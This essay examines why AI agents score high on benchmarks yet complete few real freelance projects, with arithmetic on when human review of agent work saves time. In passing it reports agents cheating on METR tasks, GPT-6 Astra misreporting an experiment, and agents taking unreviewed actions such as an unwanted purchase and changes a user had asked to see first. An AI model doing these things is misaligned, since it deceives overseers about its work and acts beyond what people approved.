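The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents succeed at a wider range of jobs. It uses 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes this standard as work that a paying client would accept. The Decoder reported that in results from July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. When the index launched eight months earlier,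 the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the July results and may well do better.

### Why are benchmark scores so much higher?

The same models do far better on many standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle games. On OSWorld 2.0, where the agent operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6%.

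Part of the difference comes from how success is measured. A model that meets nine of ten criteria on every task scores 90% on the rubric but completes no tasks. If its errors are instead spread at random, so that it meets each criterion 90% of the time, it meets all ten in only about 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰). An employer who needs all ten will find the agent much weaker than its rubric score suggests. Most benchmarks check a single condition, such as whether the final number is correct, and don't check things like whether a busy reader can understand a chart.

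Missing context is another explanation. An essay by Epoch AI examines why people who emailed one of its researchers hadn't left the writing to AI. The obstacle was usually missing information rather than the writing itself. An AI wouldn't have known what the two people had discussed last time, whether one of them was interested in a job, or when he was free. Benchmark questions, by contrast, have to include everything needed to answer them in order to be fair.

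Missing context can't explain all the failures, though, because Epoch gave its agents roughly the context a new employee gets. But unlike someone in their first month at a job, the agents had only one attempt and couldn't ask a colleague which details mattered or get comments on a draft. The test was therefore probably stricter than what a human beginner would face.

Familiarity with the project may also explain part of the gap between OpenAI's figures and METR's time horizons. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, even when it counted cheating as failure. In October, OpenAI's agents still succeeded on just under 50% of tasks estimated to take two to four hours. METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it counts as three hours might take a newcomer much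 longer, and the gap between the two results would be smaller than it looks.

Some tasks can't be checked by a program. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models on similar material. Epoch's agents were strongest at coding and data analysis and weakest at tasks involving judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found much the same for METR in November.

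Agents can still score low on tasks that are graded automatically. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers office work in simulated companies, with messages, spreadsheets and customer records spread over 47 apps. A program grades only the data the agent leaves behind, not what it says about its work. The top model on human resources tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored just 43%. This is a software vendor's own test, but the result suggests that agents struggle with scattered information and exact requirements.

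### If people check the work

One objection to these failure rates is that few people use agents the way Epoch tested them. Instead, they read the output, fix what they can and discard the rest. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted in a TechRadar article on the company's November report (Udinmwen, 2026).

The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. If the researcher has to start again after each failure, the average time per task is:

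0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours

She saves about 53 minutes per task even though the agent usually fails. Token prices aside, delegation saves time as long as checking the work takes less than the success rate multiplied by the time the task would take by hand. For a three-hour task, checking must take less than 2 hours 22 minutes at OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring, but less than 45 minutes at the 25% rate for serving code. Delegation can save more time if she can repair partly finished work.

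OpenAI's researchers evidently think coding agents are worth using despite their faults. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and people OpenAI interviewed for the report still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of careless output that somebody else has to read.

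Undetected errors can cancel out the time saved. If the researcher misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 20 hours to fix later, her average rises to 3.04 hours, slightly more than doing everything by hand. GPT-6 Astra's misreported experiment is the sort of failure she could easily miss in a half-hour check.

Checking also takes longer as agents produce more. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Mathematics is relatively easy to review, since anyone with the training can follow a proof line by line and a computer can check a formal one.

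Review prevents damage only if it happens before the agent acts. Fowler would have rejected the egg order immediately if Operator had shown it to him, and Lemkin had explicitly asked to see every change. People can tolerate a high failure rate in drafts, charts and suggested repairs, but the software has to hold purchases and deletions until somebody has reviewed them.
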